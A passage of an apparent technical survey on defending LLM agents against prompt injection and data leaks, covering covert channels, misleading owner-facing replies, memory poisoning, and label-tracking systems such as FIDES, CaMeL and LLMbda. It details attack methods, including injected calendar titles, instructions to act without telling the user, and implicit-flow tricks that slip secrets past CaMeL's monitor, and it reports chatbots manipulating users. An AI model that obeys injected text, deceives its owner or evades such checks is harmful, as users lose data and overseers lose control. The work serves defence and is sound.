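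That test assumed the agent sends messages quickly enough to keep the queue full. An agent could instead pause, leaving a gap that the receiver can see. To hide the gap from an eavesdropper, the system would have to send a dummy message whenever no real one was ready. Metere's monitor supports dummy messages but leaves them off by default because they are intrusive. Constant-rate release is also optional because it delays replies.

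### Limiting the leak

Padding messages and sending them on a schedule restricts what their size and timing can leak, with a limit that can be calculated in advance. If an eavesdropper can see only N different patterns, one run can leak at most log₂ N bits through them, whatever a hijacked model does. Suppose the system pads each of Alice's replies to one of four sizes and releases it at one of eight times. There are 4 × 8 = 32 possible patterns, so each reply can leak at most five bits through its size and timing.

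With a single message size and a single release time, only one pattern is possible, so size and timing leak nothing. But every reply must be as large as the longest one and arrive as late as the slowest one. If some tasks take 20 minutes, Alice has to wait 20 minutes even for her train's departure time. The system must also send a message when the agent fails or has nothing to say.

For messages that other people can read, Metere's monitor gives each destination a *capacity budget*, an allowance of bits that refills at a fixed rate. The monitor estimates how much hidden data a message could contain and subtracts that from the allowance. A 100-character string in base64, a common way to write data as text, can hold up to 600 bits. When the allowance runs out, the monitor delays or blocks further suspicious messages. If the allowance started empty and refilled at two bits a day, sending Alice's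 account number would take about two weeks, and sending a 128-bit encryption key would take 64 days.

This limit is only as accurate as the estimates. Metere describes them as deliberately too high, which is true for long encoded strings. But the monitor could estimate zero for a message that hides data in its word choice, since some of these methods are undetectable. The calculation from the number of possible patterns avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on detecting a signal.

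Metere doesn't aim for zero leakage, because an agent can always reveal one bit by deciding whether to send a message at all. Constant filler traffic could hide that decision from an eavesdropper, but not from a recipient who can tell real messages from filler. One bit per run also adds up if the attacker can repeat the attack.

How small the limit needs to be depends on the secret. At one bit a day, an encryption key would be safe for months if its owner replaced it regularly. The same limit would not protect the secret of whether Alice has a particular illness, because a single bit is enough to reveal it.

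## Injected content that misleads the owner

Suppose Alice has closed every channel described so far. An attacker can still mislead her by emailing her agent, because owner-only output lets the agent's replies to her through even if they are false. She may then act on a false reply in a way that gives the attacker her account number.

### Why a useful summary can't ignore the attacker

Confidentiality depends on whether the secret can change what the attacker sees. Integrity reverses the roles: it depends on whether the attacker's email can change what Alice sees. Write R(s, m) for the reply Alice receives when the secret is s and the email is m. Noninterference for integrity then requires

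R(s, m) = R(s, m′) for every secret s and every pair of emails m and m′.

An agent that met this condition would show Alice the same text whatever arrived in her inbox, so no useful summariser can meet it. For example, a correct summary of an email proposing a meeting at 3 pm would be wrong for an email proposing 4 pm. An agent that summarises both correctly must therefore give different replies, which breaks the condition.

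Choosing replies at random doesn't help. Suppose the agent does this with the same probabilities for every email, and there are n emails, no two of which share a correct summary. Any reply is correct for at most one of them, so the agent's chances of summarising each one correctly add up to at most 1, and their average is at most 1/n. If the emails differ only in which of ten meeting times they give, the agent would be right at most 10% of the time on average across the ten.

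Costa and colleagues label each piece of data with its permitted readers and everyone who may have written it. When an agent combines two pieces of data, the possible writers of the result are everyone on either list, so any summary of the attacker's email includes the attacker as a possible writer. A rule that showed Alice only text whose possible writers are all trusted would block every summary of a stranger's email.

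The attacker must therefore have some influence over the reply, and the practical question is how much more injection gives them than an honest reading of their email would. Dongol's comparison with an obedient agent suggests a way to define this extra influence. Let H(s, m) be the reply of the obedient agent, which treats the email only as material to summarise. The attacker chooses the email, so they can already get any reply that H produces for some email. Injection gives them extra control only if it produces a reply that H would not produce for any email.

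If an email contains an ordinary lie, the agent may tell its owner, "An unknown sender claims that your bank has blocked your account." As long as the obedient agent always names its source, the lie can't make it say "Your bank has blocked your account" without mentioning the email. The lie also can't make the agent misreport an email from someone else.

Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Context*, give the example of an invoice for $500 that contains an instruction to report a total of $50. An attacker who wrote the whole invoice could have put $50 on it, but the injection lets them show Alice $50 in the summary while the invoice still demands $500. Injection also lets someone who controls only a comment or a single line in a document change what Alice learns about the rest of it.

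### What FIDES leaves unchecked

FIDES, the label system Costa and colleagues built, has an integrity rule as well as a confidentiality rule. The integrity rule allows a consequential tool call, such as a payment, only if the choice of tool and all its arguments depend on trusted data alone. This prevents the attacker's email from triggering a payment.

But by default, Costa and colleagues treat replies to the user as inconsequential. When the planner (the part that decides what the agent does next) finishes with a reply, the agent loop returns it with its labels attached but doesn't check them. In Alice's example, FIDES could stop the email from causing a web request, but a fake warning from her bank would still reach her screen.

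Costa and colleagues acknowledge that this default isn't always appropriate, and explain that the check can also cover replies if it runs as soon as the planner has chosen an action, before the loop carries it out. This is a small change to the program, but the developer still has to choose a policy for replies. The rule for payments would be too strict, because it would block every summary of a stranger's email. A looser policy might let the reply through but show who might have written it, or allow only certain kinds of answer.

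Other defenses like FIDES share this gap. In *SoK*, a survey of how attackers construct injections, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) observe that even the strongest guarantees of this type cover only an agent's control flow and data flow. The model may still confuse data with instructions, which can affect its reply.

### Kinds of misleading reply

Attackers have several uses for a reply that only the owner sees:

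| Type of reply | What Alice might see | What she might do |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing link | A request to confirm her details on a web page | Enter her password on the attacker's site |
| False summary | A $500 invoice reported as $50 | Approve a bill she would have questioned |
| Planted recommendation | One supplier at the top of every comparison | Buy from that supplier |
| Invented error or account block | A notice that her subscription has expired | Give up on the task, or pay again |
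| Request for data | A question about her date of birth | Type in something the agent didn't know |

Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, demonstrated attacks of this kind on Google's Gemini assistants. The attacker sent a calendar invitation with instructions in its title, and Gemini read the title when the user asked about upcoming events. Two of the attacks required no message to anyone but the user. In one, the user then thanked Gemini, and it recommended investing in a particular Kickstarter project and gave a link to it. In the other, Gemini told the user that test results from their doctor showed a disease.

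The researchers demonstrated 14 attack scenarios, some of which went further and deleted calendar events or opened the windows of a smart home. They rated 73% of the threats they analysed as high to critical risk. The rating combines their own scores for how easy each attack is and how much harm it could do, so it doesn't measure how often attacks succeed, and they ran the attacks only on their own accounts. They scored phishing as somewhat less likely to work than the other attacks, because the victim has to supply the details, but gave it the highest score for harm to privacy. Overall, they rated phishing a "very high" risk, and spam and disinformation "medium".

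Nassi and colleagues told Google about the attacks in February 2025. Google added more confirmation steps for sensitive actions, stricter handling of links and better detection of injected text. The researchers estimate that such measures could reduce the risks to between very low and medium. Link handling and detection could help against misleading replies, but confirmation steps probably wouldn't catch a false diagnosis, because the assistant doesn't need permission to display text.

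A reply can also mislead Alice by leaving something out, and unlike a strange statement, an omission gives her no reason to question the reply. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) lists strategies that people used in a public attack competition, including telling the agent to act without mentioning it to the user. EchoLeak's email contained a similar instruction.

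### How often the attacker's content gets through

*PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) measured attacks on replies directly. Each model had to answer a question about a passage into which the researchers had inserted an instruction. They divided the instructions equally among phishing links, promotions, false account blocks and invented system failures. The simplest attack, which did not disguise the instruction, succeeded 70% of the time against GPT-5, 83% against Gemini 3 Pro and 31% against Claude Sonnet 4.5.

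Newer models have replaced all three. OpenAI's 2.87% failure rate for GPT-6 Sol comes from a different test, so the figures don't show how much of the problem remains.

A correct answer can also contain the attacker's content. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 97% for answering the original question under attack. If that score is the share of correct answers, at least 28% of its replies both answered the question and carried out the injected task. An owner who checked only whether the agent had answered the question would have accepted those replies.

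Geng and colleagues then tested disinformation that contained no instructions, only false facts that supported a wrong answer. The small open model Qwen3-4B gave the attacker's answer 81% of the time without a defence. With seven of the eight defences they tried, the attack succeeded between 44% and 82% of the time. The eighth reduced this to 1%, but with it the model also scored zero on the same questions when there was no attack.

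Defences that look for instructions find little in such text. The attacker may also have no more control than they would over an obedient agent, since an honest reader of a false document would report false facts too, though the obedient agent would at least say where the claim came from. Geng and colleagues cite OpenAI's observation that effective attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, and that defending against them without more context amounts to defending against misinformation.

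Chang and colleagues studied attacks that stay close to the owner's task. They had a language model rewrite 40 test cases from AgentDojo, a common benchmark. Each rewritten injection concerned the same topic as the task, applied only under some condition, and changed the content of the agent's actions without adding new actions. GPT-5.6 Luna had resisted all 40 original attacks, but with no added defence, seven of the rewritten ones (17.5%) succeeded.

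One attack succeeded against CaMeL, a defence that keeps untrusted text away from the model planning the agent's actions. But with CaMeL, the agent completed only 27.5% of its owner's tasks. When another language model removed suspected instructions first, three attacks succeeded and the agent completed 90% of tasks. Eight attacks succeeded against MELON, which compares the agent's behaviour with and without the owner's real task.

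With only 40 cases, the difference between seven and eight is not meaningful, and the true rate without a defence could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 32%. The researchers had also chosen this model partly because it did so well on the original cases, so some increase was likely. The category includes changes to tool-call arguments, such as the recipient of a payment, as well as changes to replies. Still, the experiment shows that a model with a perfect score on a standard benchmark can be vulnerable to attacks of this sort.

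### Recommendations planted in memory

Companies already try to influence what assistants recommend. Microsoft (2026) describes websites with "Summarize with AI" buttons that open the visitor's AI assistant with a prefilled request. It contains an instruction to summarize the page, but also one to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. If the assistant saves this second instruction, it can affect answers weeks later, when the owner has forgotten the button.

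Microsoft reviewed AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts of this type from 31 companies. These were ordinary businesses in industries including health, finance and legal services. Free tools make it easy to add such a button to a website, and their makers advertise them as a way to "build presence in AI memory".

These are counts of attempts. Microsoft doesn't measure how many recommendations changed or whether anyone bought anything as a result. It reports that the attempts' effect varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce some earlier cases in its own Copilot.

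Owner-only output doesn't stop this attack, because saving a memory sends no message. Integrity labels might miss it too, because the instruction arrives as part of the owner's request, which FIDES would normally label as trusted. A developer could fix this by treating any text that a link fills in as untrusted until the owner has edited or confirmed it.

Microsoft advises people to review what their assistant has stored and delete anything they don't recognise. It also suggests asking the assistant to explain a suspicious recommendation and give references. Its answer could reveal that the case for a product is weak, but the assistant is still working from the planted memory, so it is safer to check the references independently.

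### How the owner carries a secret out

A misleading reply becomes a leak when Alice acts on it in a way the attacker can see. She might click a link and fill in a form, answer the attacker's email, or paste the agent's text into a public page. Let A(s, r) be what the attacker sees of Alice's actions when her secret is s and the agent shows her the reply r. The attacker's view is then

V(s, m) = A(s, R(s, m)).

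The owner's actions can depend on a secret even if the agent's reply doesn't. Suppose the agent writes "Your bank needs you to confirm your account number on this page" whatever the number is, and the attacker controls the page. The reply contains nothing private, so the monitor doesn't block it. If Alice, the owner, then types in her number, the attacker gets it even though everything the agent sent satisfied noninterference.

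An attacker can also obtain secrets that the agent cannot access. Alice knows passwords and security answers that she would never put in her mailbox, and a convincing reply from the agent could persuade her to reveal them. In Willison's terms, Alice can supply two of the three ingredients of data theft, the private data and a way to send it to the attacker. Running the agent with fewer permissions does not protect against this.

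Information that Alice types into the agent's own chat is different, because it hasn't yet left the chat. *VortexPIA* (Cui, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents an injection that makes an assistant ask its user for personal details. The injected text lists made-up details and presents them as information the user supplied earlier. It then tells the model to ask for the same details again without repeating what is on the list. This makes an unusual request look like a routine check.

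The attack scored 90.9% on Qwen2.5-72B and an average of 86.12% on two open-source applications. Two language models produced these scores by rating how many questions the assistant asked, how sensitive they were and how likely a user was to answer. No people took part, so the scores don't measure what share of users would reveal their data. The two models' scores also differed considerably, at 65.75% and 97.75% for one of the applications.

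Cui and colleagues assume that the provider would train a later model on the conversation and that the attacker would extract the details from that model. They tested only the first stage, in which the assistant asks Alice for the details. The later stages wouldn't work if the provider didn't train on her chats. One shorter route is possible if the agent saves her answers and a later session can email strangers, because a second injection could then send the answers out.

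### Experiments with people

In *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (2025), Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues measured what people reveal. They randomly assigned 502 participants to chatbots with different hidden instructions. Some chatbots were benign. Others asked for personal information openly, asked for it after giving useful help, or combined their questions with sympathy, stories about other people and assurances of confidentiality.

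More than 90% of the people who talked to a malicious chatbot disclosed personal data. When a form asked for such data in return for a more personalised chat, only 24% provided any. People most often disclosed their age, hobbies and country, and less often revealed more sensitive facts such as their health conditions and income.

The two blunter approaches collected the most data, but some of it was false. The researchers confirmed that 40 participants had given false details. Of these, 33 had talked to a blunt chatbot and only four to a sympathetic one. The sympathetic chatbots collected less data than the blunt ones but more than the benign ones, and participants trusted them about as much as they trusted the benign ones. An attacker who wants accurate information may therefore do better with a sympathetic chatbot than with a blunt one.

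*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025) measured assistants' influence on decisions by having 233 participants rate four options before and after a conversation with an assistant. Assistants with hidden objectives moved participants' preferences significantly towards harmful options. Giving the assistants established manipulation strategies did not increase the harm, which suggests that an attacker might need to supply only a goal.

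*Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) makes a similar point about injections into agents that offer suggestions unprompted. The attacker needs only a general instruction, because the agent's normal personalisation then adapts it to the user. The study also examines whether users authorise the manipulated suggestions, since they might not act on them, but its users are simulated.

These studies apply only partly to Alice. Zhan and colleagues put their malicious instructions in the system prompt, the developer's instructions to the model, which applied throughout the conversation. Instructions injected through an email must first overcome the model's training to resist them, and they may affect only one reply. Study participants may also reveal more than usual because they trust the researchers, or less because they have only just met the chatbot. An owner who has relied on an agent for months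 could be more trusting than these participants. Changing someone's opinion about an investment is also different from getting them to type a bank account number into a website.

The chance that an attack works is the chance that it takes over the reply multiplied by the chance that the owner then acts on it. Suppose 3% of injected emails take over the reply and, purely for illustration, 10% of misled owners do what it suggests. Each email then has a 0.3% chance of success, although an attacker can send many. The tests of models estimate how often attacks take over the reply in particular settings. Neither Zhan and colleagues' study nor the work on decisions measured how often owners then act on it, because neither gave an injected email to a participant's own agent.

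### Warnings

The strongest evidence for warnings comes from Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*. They had 488 people seek advice from an agent with a harmful hidden objective, such as steering someone who asked about money towards risky decisions. For 238 of them, the chat window showed a warning after the agent's third reply, then tagged each manipulative message. On request, it also highlighted the relevant words and explained the agent's likely motive. These participants' beliefs shifted 78% less towards the agent's objective than those of the 250 who saw no warnings.

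The warnings relied on information that Alice's software wouldn't have. The researchers instructed the agent to choose its tactic and hidden motive before writing each reply, and the tags came from that plan. When two of the researchers tried to identify manipulation in 100 replies from the text alone, they agreed only moderately, scoring between 0.35 and 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A language model's agreement with them was barely better than chance, at between 0.01 and 0.11.

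The 78% figure therefore reflects the effect of accurate warnings, which nobody yet knows how to produce from the text. Everyone in the experiment talked to a manipulative agent, so it also didn't test how people react to false alarms. In ordinary use, most replies are honest, so a poor detector would raise many false alarms, and Alice might learn to ignore it.

A warning based on where the text came from would be easier to get right. Once the agent has read an email from a stranger, the monitor can mark the reply without assessing whether it is manipulative. But every summary of a stranger's email would then carry the same warning, including the harmless ones.

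### Showing sources and quoting them

A more informative mark would list the sources beside each summary, with each sender's address and a way to open the original message. Alice could then notice that a warning supposedly from her bank is based on an email from someone else. Trusted code has to add this information, because a hijacked model could leave out the attacker's email or cite a respectable source instead.

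If the agent has read 50 messages, a list of 50 senders won't help Alice much. The agent could summarise each message in a separate session that contains no other untrusted text, and the program could put the sender's name above each result. The attacker's email could then distort only its own summary. But the agent couldn't answer questions that require comparing messages, such as which of three suppliers is cheapest.

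Smith and colleagues interviewed 12 people who had tried an early version of their design. Participants noticed small tags under messages but rarely used a detailed panel beside the chat. Alice might rarely use a long list of sources, too.

Quotation limits the attacker further. The model could choose which sentences of an email to show, and the program could copy them exactly and display them under the sender's name. Every sentence in the reply would then be one the attacker had openly written. An email of 20 sentences allows 2²⁰ possible selections, or 20 bits of choice, which is far less than a model has when it writes freely. An injected instruction could still change which sentences appear, though, and leaving out one sentence can reverse the meaning of a contract.

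The program should quote only text that Alice could see if she opened the email. Chang and colleagues explain that an attacker can hide instructions in parts of a web page that the browser doesn't display, such as comments in its code. If the program quoted hidden text, the quotation would be exact, but Alice couldn't find it in the original. Quotations from visible text can still contain lies or phishing links, so the program should show links as plain text.

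### Fixed answer formats

Restricting the form of the answer firmly limits the attacker's influence. Costa and colleagues have a *quarantined model*, a separate model without tools, read the untrusted text and force its output into a format chosen beforehand. A yes-or-no answer, for example, gives the attacker at most one bit of influence. Costa and colleagues use such limits to decide when untrusted data may affect a tool call, but the same calculation applies to replies.

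Suppose Alice's agent reports each email by choosing one of four categories, one of three urgency levels, and either a day of the week or no date. There are 4 × 3 × 8 = 96 possible reports, so the attacker has at most log₂ 96 ≈ 6.6 bits of influence over each one. No report can contain a phishing link, an invented error message or a request for her password, because the program supplies all the wording.

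The attacker can still choose the most harmful of the 96. The format limits how many things the agent can report, but doesn't ensure that the report is true. If Alice asks whether a message is really from her bank, she could lose the account because of a single wrong bit. A numerical format wouldn't prevent the false invoice total either, since $50 and $500 are both valid amounts. For questions like these, the program should check the answer against something the attacker doesn't control, such as the bank's own records or a purchase order.

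Fixed formats also remove much of what makes a language model useful. They suit sorting mail and extracting dates better than explaining a complicated letter. Developers can still use them for messages that Alice is likely to obey, such as notices about errors, expired subscriptions and sign-ins. If these notices appear only in a part of the screen that the model can't write to, Alice can more easily recognise a similar notice in the chat as false.

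### Could the attacker have phished the owner anyway?

An attacker who can email Alice's agent can usually email Alice directly, so if she would believe a fake message from her bank, the attacker usually doesn't need the agent to deceive her. That is some reason not to blame the agent when it accurately reports a lie and names the sender. A good agent could even make Alice safer by pointing out that the address doesn't belong to her bank.

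When the injection takes over the reply, Alice no longer sees clues that would have helped her, such as the strange address, the clumsy wording or the fact that a stranger wrote to her at all. Nassi and colleagues argue that people implicitly trust Google's assistant in a way they don't trust emails or text messages, and may therefore be more willing to enter details on a site it links to. This is plausible, but they didn't test it.

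The assistant also reads things that Alice doesn't. An instruction in a calendar title, a long attachment or the comments under an article could reach her as advice from her own assistant, even though she would never have read the original. If the assistant saves the instruction, it may not affect the assistant's answers until she asks about a relevant subject.

Most importantly, the agent can use Alice's private data to make the deception convincing. The sender of an ordinary phishing email has to guess which bank she uses. A hijacked agent can name the bank, mention last week's payment and refer to the right branch, even if the attacker knows none of these facts. Restricting output to the owner doesn't prevent this, because Alice is allowed to read all of it.

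An experiment could measure how much this adds to the risk. Researchers could send the same false request to one group by ordinary email and to another through an assistant's summary, with and without personal details, and count how many people in each group comply.

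## Tracking secrets and untrusted text through a language model

Owner-only output checks only a message's recipient, which is no longer enough once Alice lets her agent write to anyone else. If she wants it to tell her colleague Bob which train she is taking, a monitor that checks only the recipient can't distinguish a message containing her departure time from one containing her account number, because both would go to Bob.

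Saved memory causes the same problem. When a session that can email Bob reads notes from an earlier session, the monitor needs a record of where those notes came from.

Taint tracking labels secrets and untrusted text, then passes those labels to whatever the agent computes from them. In an ordinary program, the code shows which inputs go into each result. A language model has no comparable code to inspect, since every word in its context can affect every word it writes.

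### Denning's lattice

The usual rules for combining labels come from Dorothy Denning's 1976 model. It arranges labels in a *lattice*, an ordered set in which any two labels can be combined. The order, written ⊑, means "may flow to". Public data may flow to a secret place, so public ⊑ secret, but secret data may not flow to a public one. For integrity, trusted ⊑ untrusted, because trusted data may go wherever untrusted data may go.

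Costa and colleagues combine secrecy and trust into a single label, which gives four labels in the simplest case. Trusted public data is at the bottom and may flow anywhere. Untrusted secret data is at the top and may flow only to places with the same label. Trusted secret data and untrusted public data lie between them, and neither may flow to places labeled for the other.

The *join* of two labels, written ⊔, is the lowest label to which both may flow. For example,

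(trusted, secret) ⊔ (untrusted, public) = (untrusted, secret).

Anything computed from several inputs takes the join of their labels. For the reader lists in FIDES, the join is the people who appear on every input's list. Labels can therefore rise during a computation but fall only through a deliberate exception.

### How FIDES carries labels

FIDES applies these rules at each turn of the agent loop:

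1. The owner's request and the developer's instructions start as trusted and public, unless the developer chooses other labels.
2. Each tool labels the data it returns, and different fields can have different labels. A mail server may be able to authenticate a sender's address, for example, while the body of the email stays untrusted.
3. When the loop queries the model, the response takes the join of the labels on everything in the query. FIDES doesn't try to work out which parts the model used.
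4. If the response requests a tool call, the loop checks the labels on the call and its arguments against a policy, and makes the call only if they pass.
5. The tool's result takes the join of the labels on the call, its arguments and any stored data the tool may have read. Stored data that the tool may have changed takes this label too.

Suppose Alice asks her agent to summarise the attacker's email and then tell Bob when her train leaves. As before, the agent has already looked up her account number.

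| Step | Label on the context afterwards |
|---|---|
| Receives Alice's request | Trusted, anyone may read |
| Looks up the account number | Trusted, only Alice may read |
| Reads the attacker's email | Untrusted, only Alice may read |
| Looks up the public timetable | Untrusted, only Alice may read |
| Tries to send Bob the departure time | The monitor refuses the call |

The departure time is public and unrelated to the account number or the email. But the model had both in its context when it wrote the message, so the message inherits their labels, and Bob isn't a permitted reader.

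The email also makes everything the agent produces after reading it untrusted. If Alice had asked the agent to pay her rent as well, to an account she named, the monitor would refuse the payment unless the agent made it before opening the email. Researchers call this *label creep*. The approach is secure, but one message from a stranger can stop the agent from doing anything consequential for the rest of the session.

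### Hiding text from the planner

FIDES limits label creep by keeping some text out of the planner's context. If a tool result would raise the context's label, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the planner's model only the variable's name, such as "#read_emails_0". The model can use that name as an argument in a later call, and the loop substitutes the real text just before the call.

Suppose Alice asks the agent to send Bob her three newest emails. The planner calls the mail tool, receives the name of a variable that holds the emails, and passes that name to the messaging tool. If an attacker wrote one of the emails, the attacker's text may end up in the message, but it never reaches the model that chose the tool and the recipient. A policy can then require a trusted recipient while allowing untrusted text in the message. The emails keep their reader labels, so the monitor still checks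 whether Bob may read them.

If Alice wants Bob to receive a summary of the emails, the planner sends the variable containing them to a quarantined model, which has no tools. FIDES stores the model's summary in a new variable. An injected instruction could make the quarantined model return an empty or false summary, but it couldn't make the planner choose another recipient.

This works for tasks that Costa and colleagues call *data independent*, where the same sequence of tool calls is right whatever the data contains. Other tasks depend on the data, such as when Alice asks the agent to add a meeting to her calendar only if one of the emails requests it. The planner then has to find out whether any email does. It can open the variable, which taints its context, or get a yes-or-no answer from the quarantined model, which a policy may allow as an exception because the answer carries so little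 information.

### Explicit secrecy

FIDES is designed to provide *explicit secrecy*, a weaker property than noninterference. Each path, meaning one particular sequence of steps, has a function g that turns the stored data before the steps into the stored data after them. Suppose d₁ and d₂ are two versions of the stored data that agree on everything public. Explicit secrecy requires that if a run starting from d₁ can take the path, then g(d₁) and g(d₂) also agree on everything public.

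The definition therefore applies the same steps to both secrets, whereas noninterference lets the steps depend on the secret and then compares what the attacker sees.

If the agent copies Alice's account number onto a public page, the same steps post 1111 with one version of the data and 2222 with the other, which violates explicit secrecy. But suppose a tool posts a fixed out-of-office notice, and the agent calls it only if the account number is odd. The path with the call posts the same notice whatever the number is, and the path without it posts nothing, so both paths satisfy explicit secrecy. Yet anyone who checks for the notice learns whether the number is odd.

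FIDES's confidentiality rule allows this leak because it checks only the labels on a call's arguments, and this call has no arguments. The leak is an implicit flow, like the choices among links that SNOOP used to infer an owner's question.

Costa and colleagues accept such leaks to avoid the near-total ban on visible calls that noninterference would require. They note that web browsers and TaintDroid, a system for tracking private data on Android phones, accept the same trade-off. Garby and colleagues object that explicit secrecy is weakest where data and control are interchangeable, and that attackers can make leaks through control efficient. This is a serious problem for agents because an injected sentence is data that can determine what the agent does next. A hijacked model could reveal Alice's whole account number by making 27 such choices in a row.

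### FIDES on AgentDojo

In 2025, Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, which has 97 user tasks and 36 injection tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o and an attack written by someone who knows the agent's tools. The attack succeeded 152 times against a basic agent and 21 times against FIDES with its policy checks off. With the checks on, it never succeeded against either agent. The checks therefore provided the security, and the variables mainly helped the agent keep working with the checks on.

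The count of zero successful attacks depends partly on how the researchers counted. AgentDojo's scoring recorded three successes against FIDES with the checks on, but the researchers discounted them after inspection. One of their reasons for discounting a case was that the attack changed some text without changing the agent's actions or leaking a secret. An attack that produced a misleading summary could be discounted for that reason.

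The checks also stopped legitimate work. The table shows the share of tasks each agent completed when nobody was attacking it.

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Basic, with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

With the checks on, the basic agent's average completion rate fell from 84% to 42%, while FIDES completed 50%. FIDES did worse than the basic agent on travel tasks for two reasons. The policy allowed many travel tools even after untrusted reads, so the checks didn't lower the basic agent's completion rate there, and GPT-4o often misused variables. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger model at the time, FIDES completed 68% of travel tasks, and its average lead over the basic agent grew from 8 to 16 percentage points.

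Current models are far more capable than either of these and would probably handle variables better, but they still couldn't complete tasks that the policy forbids. Many of the banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the integrity rule is meant to prevent.

### Two leaks in CaMeL

CaMeL is a similar system, but its planning model writes a program for the whole task. A separate model reads untrusted text, and an interpreter tracks labels while the program runs. Garby and colleagues found two ways for secrets to get past this tracking.

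CaMeL correctly blocks a program that emails the attacker if Alice's balance is above the threshold. Whether the email is sent depends on the balance, so CaMeL treats the email as secret. The first leak gets around this with two variables, here called "rich" and "temp". CaMeL raises a variable's label only if the program actually changes it.

| Instruction | If the balance is high | If the balance is low |
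|---|---|---|
| Set rich and temp to true | Both are public | Both are public |
| If the balance is high, set temp to false | Temp becomes false and secret | Skipped, so temp stays true and public |
| If temp is true, set rich to false | Skipped, so rich stays true and public | Rich becomes false and stays public |
| If rich is true, email the attacker | The email goes out | No email goes out |

At the end, "rich" is true exactly when the balance is high, but its label is public in both runs. When the balance is high, the third instruction doesn't run, so a monitor that only follows executed instructions doesn't taint "rich". J. S. Fenton described this problem in 1974, and later researchers rediscovered it.

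The standard repair is to stop a program whenever it is about to change a public variable based on a secret. This program would stop at the second instruction if the balance was high, and finish without sending an email if it was low. The attacker receives no email either way, but could still learn one bit by finding out whether the program stopped early.

CaMeL's second leak lets an attacker collect such bits repeatedly. When an attempt fails, an ordinary Python loop outside the interpreter starts another. Whether the policy blocked the first attempt can depend on a secret, but the loop doesn't track labels, so the next attempt starts untainted. Each attempt can test a different bit of Alice's account number, so the attacker can eventually recover all of it. Garby and colleagues report that CaMeL censors the error messages it passes between attempts, but has no formal guarantee that this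 prevents the leak.

They also found that inserting an untrusted value into fixed text made the result trusted. These faults are all mistakes in the ordinary code around the language model, and none depends on how the model behaves. Label systems need that code to be exactly right.

### What LLMbda guarantees

In LLMbda, a language designed by Garby and colleagues, every value has a label, and so does the conversation with the model. The interpreter also tracks the label of the decisions that led to the current instruction. If the model writes code after reading a secret, that code runs under a secret label. A program can clear a conversation or copy it for temporary use, and developers can use these operations to build a quarantined model where they need one.

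Their theorem is that a result can depend only on inputs whose labels may flow to the result's own label. The theorem is *termination-insensitive*, meaning it doesn't cover whether the program finishes, including whether a failed policy check stops it.

The earlier limit applies to a program that behaves randomly, so switching between two secrets can change the outcome probabilities by no more than the average chance of not finishing. Suppose a program hangs 10% of the time with either of two account numbers. With 1111, it publicly posts "yes" 60% of the time and "no" 30% of the time. With 2222, the limit allows 50% and 40%, but not 45% and 45%.

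The permitted difference is small for one run of a program that nearly always finishes. But an attacker who can see that a run stopped, and can start another, could extract a secret one bit at a time. The researchers' own agent, Randori, avoids CaMeL's retry loop by having the model write a program, test it on artificial data and correct its mistakes before the program runs on the owner's real data. An error caused by a real secret therefore can't shape the next attempt.

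Garby and colleagues tested Randori on AgentDojo's banking tasks. They combined 16 tasks with nine attacks and ran each of the 144 pairs three times on each of three models, for a total of 1,296 runs. Two attacks succeeded. In 97 of the pairs, the agent's plan would never use the tools the attack needed, so the labels mattered only in the 423 runs of the other 47 pairs. The two successes are about 0.5% of those runs.

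In both successful attacks, the user had told the agent to read a file and make the payment described in it, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. The agent's program was written to treat the file as trusted, which is called endorsement. Removing endorsement allowed the labels to block the attack, but it also reduced the share of tasks the agent completed when there was no attack, from 75% to 62.5% with one model and from 64.6% to 54.2% with another.

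With GPT-5.2, Randori completed 75% of tasks when not under attack. CaMeL completed 66.7% with its policy checks off and 37.5% with them on. These figures have margins of error of 19 to 27 percentage points because there were only 16 different tasks.

The theorem is a much stronger reason than the benchmark to trust LLMbda on confidentiality. AgentDojo checks whether an attack achieved its goal, so an agent could score perfectly while leaking bits through untaken branches. The theorem rules out such leaks in every LLMbda program, but it depends on developers labeling each data source correctly and putting checks on every sensitive tool. It also treats tools and data as part of the program, when in practice they are on other people's computers.

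### Tracing a flow afterwards

Whole-context labels show that a secret or an injection might have affected an action, but not whether it did. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and Tang, 2026) describes NeuroTaint, which examines an agent's logs after a run to try to find out. It looks for three kinds of flow that matching exact text would miss.

The first is paraphrase. In one example, a web page contains an instruction for a research agent to rewrite a confidential patient note in an analyst's style and include it in its report. The report gives the patient's diagnosis and treatment in new words. The second is influence on a decision. A poisoned search result includes a rule that the agent must submit its findings to a certain address before running any code, and the agent calls a tool that sends them there. The third is memory. The agent stores a confidential sales forecast and uses it in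 a report three days later, in a session whose log has no record of where the forecast came from.

NeuroTaint builds a graph of where each piece of text came from and saves it between sessions. When the agent reaches a sink, NeuroTaint compares the outgoing text with each possible source. It looks for a unique marker it added to the source, then for shared wording, then for similar meaning, first across the whole source and then in smaller pieces. If it finds no match, it asks a language model whether the agent would have made the same call if the source had been replaced by something neutral.

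The researchers tested NeuroTaint on TaintBench, a set of 400 scenarios in 20 agent frameworks. Data from a source reached or influenced a sink in half of the scenarios. NeuroTaint missed 13 flows and raised 16 false alarms, for an F1 score of 0.928, compared with 0.522 for a baseline modelled on FIDES.

The gap between those scores is poor evidence against FIDES itself. Cai and colleagues built the benchmark around the flows that NeuroTaint was designed to find, although they fixed its labels before comparing the systems. On two existing benchmarks that test whether an agent acted unsafely, the systems scored almost the same. The baseline also reported nothing in four of the 20 frameworks. Flagging every scenario would have scored 0.667.

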